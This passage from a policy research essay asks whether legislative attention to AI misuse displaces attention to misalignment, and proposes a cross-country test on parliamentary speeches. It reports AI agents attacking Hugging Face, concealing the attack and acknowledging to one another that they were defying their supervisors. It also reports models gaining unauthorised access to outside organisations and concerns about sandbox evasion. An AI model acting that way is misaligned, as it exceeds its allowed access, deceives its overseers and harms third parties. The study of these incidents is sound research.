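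Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the firm had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if it wanted the public to dwell on those risks. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

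These are good replies to people who assert a causal effect without evidence, but they are weaker as evidence that no displacement occurred. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on signs that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Similarly, misalignment's share can fall while the number of documents about it rises. One trade-off they concede is that removing bias and toxicity from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

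Neither work can establish whether attention to misuse crowds out attention to misalignment, because both compare immediate harms with extinction risks, and misuse falls into both categories. Hoes and Gilardi count deepfake pornography and misinformation among the immediate harms, while Swoboda and colleagues treat AI-designed weapons as one of the two main routes to extinction. Both works also examine whether the more speculative danger displaces the more familiar one, which is the reverse of the crowding-out claim.

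Individual concern is a poor model of a government's attention. A survey participant can raise two ratings without giving anything up, but a committee with time for one hearing can't hold two, and an institute can't spend the same salary on both a virologist and an alignment researcher. Surveys could therefore find no displacement even if one risk displaced the other in budgets and calendars. They could also find displacement where budgets show none, because worried voters can persuade a government to spend more in total.

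### Congress before and after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, members of Congress reacted first to a model that was very good at finding software flaws, then to models that broke into real systems during tests. This sequence looks like a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher change one factor.

On 13 May, 35 House members sent a letter to the National Cyber Director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and more than 99% of the flaws it found were still unfixed. Most of the letter's seven requests are about finding, reporting and fixing such flaws. The letter also covers weapons research and the theft of model weights, but doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control.

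A count would classify this letter as entirely or almost entirely about misuse. But the letter also asks the government to monitor sudden jumps in what models can do, including in AI research, and to consider what secure environments future systems might need. Officials could use both measures against loss of control, as the institution-building view predicts. The letter also emphasizes hacking largely because of who it was addressed to. Nathaniel Moran and Raja Krishnamoorthi signed it after both had raised loss of control at the House hearing in June 2025, and it would be rash to conclude from the letter that they had lost interest in that risk.

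OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Both events changed the discussion. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on AI containment to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI safety (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 3 September, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. He referred to the attack and said that companies acknowledged they were "losing control" of their technology (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

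Counting such statements before and after July could show whether mentions of loss of control rose, by how much, and whether mentions of misuse fell. A rise in one without a fall in the other would be evidence against the strictest version of the crowding-out claim, in which the two risks share a fixed amount of attention. Members' statements in the autumn also suggest that this version is wrong. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for more rigorous testing of models for both security threats and sandbox evasion (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In November, 26 House members formed an AI safety caucus whose announcement mentioned "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control" in the same sentence (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

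Interest in hacking continued. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter dated 17 November urging the government's Super Intelligence Task Force to confront AI-enabled cyber threats. Despite the task force's name, the letter is mainly about attackers exploiting software faster than organisations can repair it. Two of its four examples are harder to classify: banks that can't tell whether an AI agent is acting for a customer, and a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server without permission.

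### Why the incidents can't isolate a cause

The count still couldn't show whether attention to misuse reduces attention to misalignment, because the incidents involve both risks. The Hugging Face attack was a computer break-in, but Axios reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked of them, and tried to hide it. Eisensee and Strömberg rejected elections and American disasters as substitutes for the Olympics because such events affect politics directly. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack fails as a test of crowding out because it directly raised interest in both risks.

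The result of a displacement test can also depend on how coders classify a single event. Suppose that legislators made 10 statements about misuse and 5 about misalignment in the spring, and that in the autumn they made the same number plus 20 about an attack that could fit either category. If coders count those 20 as misuse, the ratio of misuse to misalignment statements rises from 2 to 6. If they count them as misalignment, it falls to 0.4.

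A monthly count would also mix the effects of the break-ins with those of other events. On the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The following week, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LaCasse cites sources who said that his resignation was a large part of the motive for a Senate safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. OpenAI was lobbying Congress for safety legislation at the same time.

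Following the same people over time removes some of the noise. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announces a letter of 16 September in which ten House members called the recent incidents "warning shots". Five of the ten had also signed the May letter, so 14% of the 35 May signers signed again in September, compared with about 1% of the other 400 House members. All three co-chairs of the November caucus had also signed in May. If concern about hacking used up a member's attention, the May signers should have been less likely than other members to sign in September. But the obvious explanation is that some members take a lasting interest in AI and sign most letters about it, which would also hide a modest amount of displacement.

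Letters take little effort to write, whereas committees have limited time for hearings. In September, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected complaints that Congress had held almost no hearings on AI. One critic said that the Senate committee responsible for technology had none scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports. If that is right, something other than AI misuse kept misalignment off the committee's calendar.

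### A feasible test

No published study appears to have tested directly whether attention to misuse reduces attention to misalignment. The quickest first step would be to reanalyse Hoes and Gilardi's public data. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, and all groups rated existential risks, so a researcher could check whether reading about immediate harms lowered concern about existential risks. Some of those immediate harms aren't misuse, so a new experiment should use headlines about criminals and hackers instead. It would also need to be large, because an experiment with a standard error of 0.15 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 points or more, and detecting an effect of 0.2 points would take four times as many participants.

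The best way to test for displacement in governments is probably to use misuse incidents, which often strike one country at a time. A wave of AI-assisted fraud or a deepfake scandal in one country should raise attention to misuse more in that country's parliament than elsewhere. News about models that deceive their developers, by contrast, reaches every parliament at about the same time. The timing and location of misuse incidents also have little to do with whether a parliament was about to become more interested in misalignment. Researchers could therefore use these incidents as the study of disaster relief used the Olympics.

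Much of the data exists in the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected, which researchers could code with dates and countries hidden. Treating each parliament in each quarter as one observation, they could compare parliaments whose countries had a misuse incident that quarter with parliaments whose countries had none. They would have to leave out incidents in which a model acted against its operator's wishes, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

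Some apparently clear cases of misuse are ambiguous. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had directed Anthropic's AI to attack 30 organisations. People were plainly responsible, but the letter also quotes Anthropic's description of an attack carried out largely "without human intervention". That could make a reader think about loss of control, so fraud and deepfakes are safer examples of misuse.

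The calculation compares changes in the two groups of parliaments. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Speeches per 10,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, countries with an incident | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Misuse, other countries | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Misalignment, countries with an incident | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Misalignment, other countries | 10 | 18 | +8 |

Speeches about misuse rose by 30 in the affected countries and by 10 in the comparison countries, so the incidents led to 20 additional misuse speeches. Speeches about misalignment rose by 2 in the affected countries and by 8 in the comparison countries, so there were 6 fewer than expected. Each additional misuse speech therefore displaced 0.3 misalignment speeches. Counting speeches only in the affected countries would have missed this displacement, because misalignment speeches increased there too.

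Researchers should decide in advance how much displacement would matter, so that a result can refute the claim that attention to misuse displaces attention to misalignment. They might choose a loss of 0.1 misalignment speeches per additional misuse speech. The result would then refute the claim, at least for parliamentary debate, if the incidents clearly raised attention to misuse and the 95% interval excluded a loss of more than 0.1. An interval from −0.6 to +0.4 would be inconclusive because it includes both larger losses and gains.

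The interval could well be wide. Chueri and Törnberg's 19,411 speeches amount to about 15 per parliament per month, and fewer than one of those would be about misalignment if it came up as rarely as it does in US federal documents. Researchers would need to combine many incidents and extend the data beyond April 2026. They should also check that the two groups of parliaments were following similar trends before the incidents, and find out which subjects lost time to misuse, which might be AI and jobs or something unrelated to AI.

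Debates are only one kind of attention, so the test would be worth repeating with committee hearings, where time is scarcer. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) used congressional hearings to study how politicians respond to sudden surges of news in *The non-linear effect of information on political attention*. However, comparing committees within one legislature could mislead. If a committee busy with hacking passed three hours of misalignment hearings to another committee, the comparison would show a loss of six hours, because the first committee would lose three and the second would gain three, even though Congress's total time on misalignment had not changed.

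The result can also depend on when attention is measured. A fraud scandal could push misalignment out of debates for three months, yet two years later lead a government to set up a testing institute that studies both risks. A study should measure both periods, because the first quarter alone would favour the crowding-out claim and the second year alone would favour its opponents.
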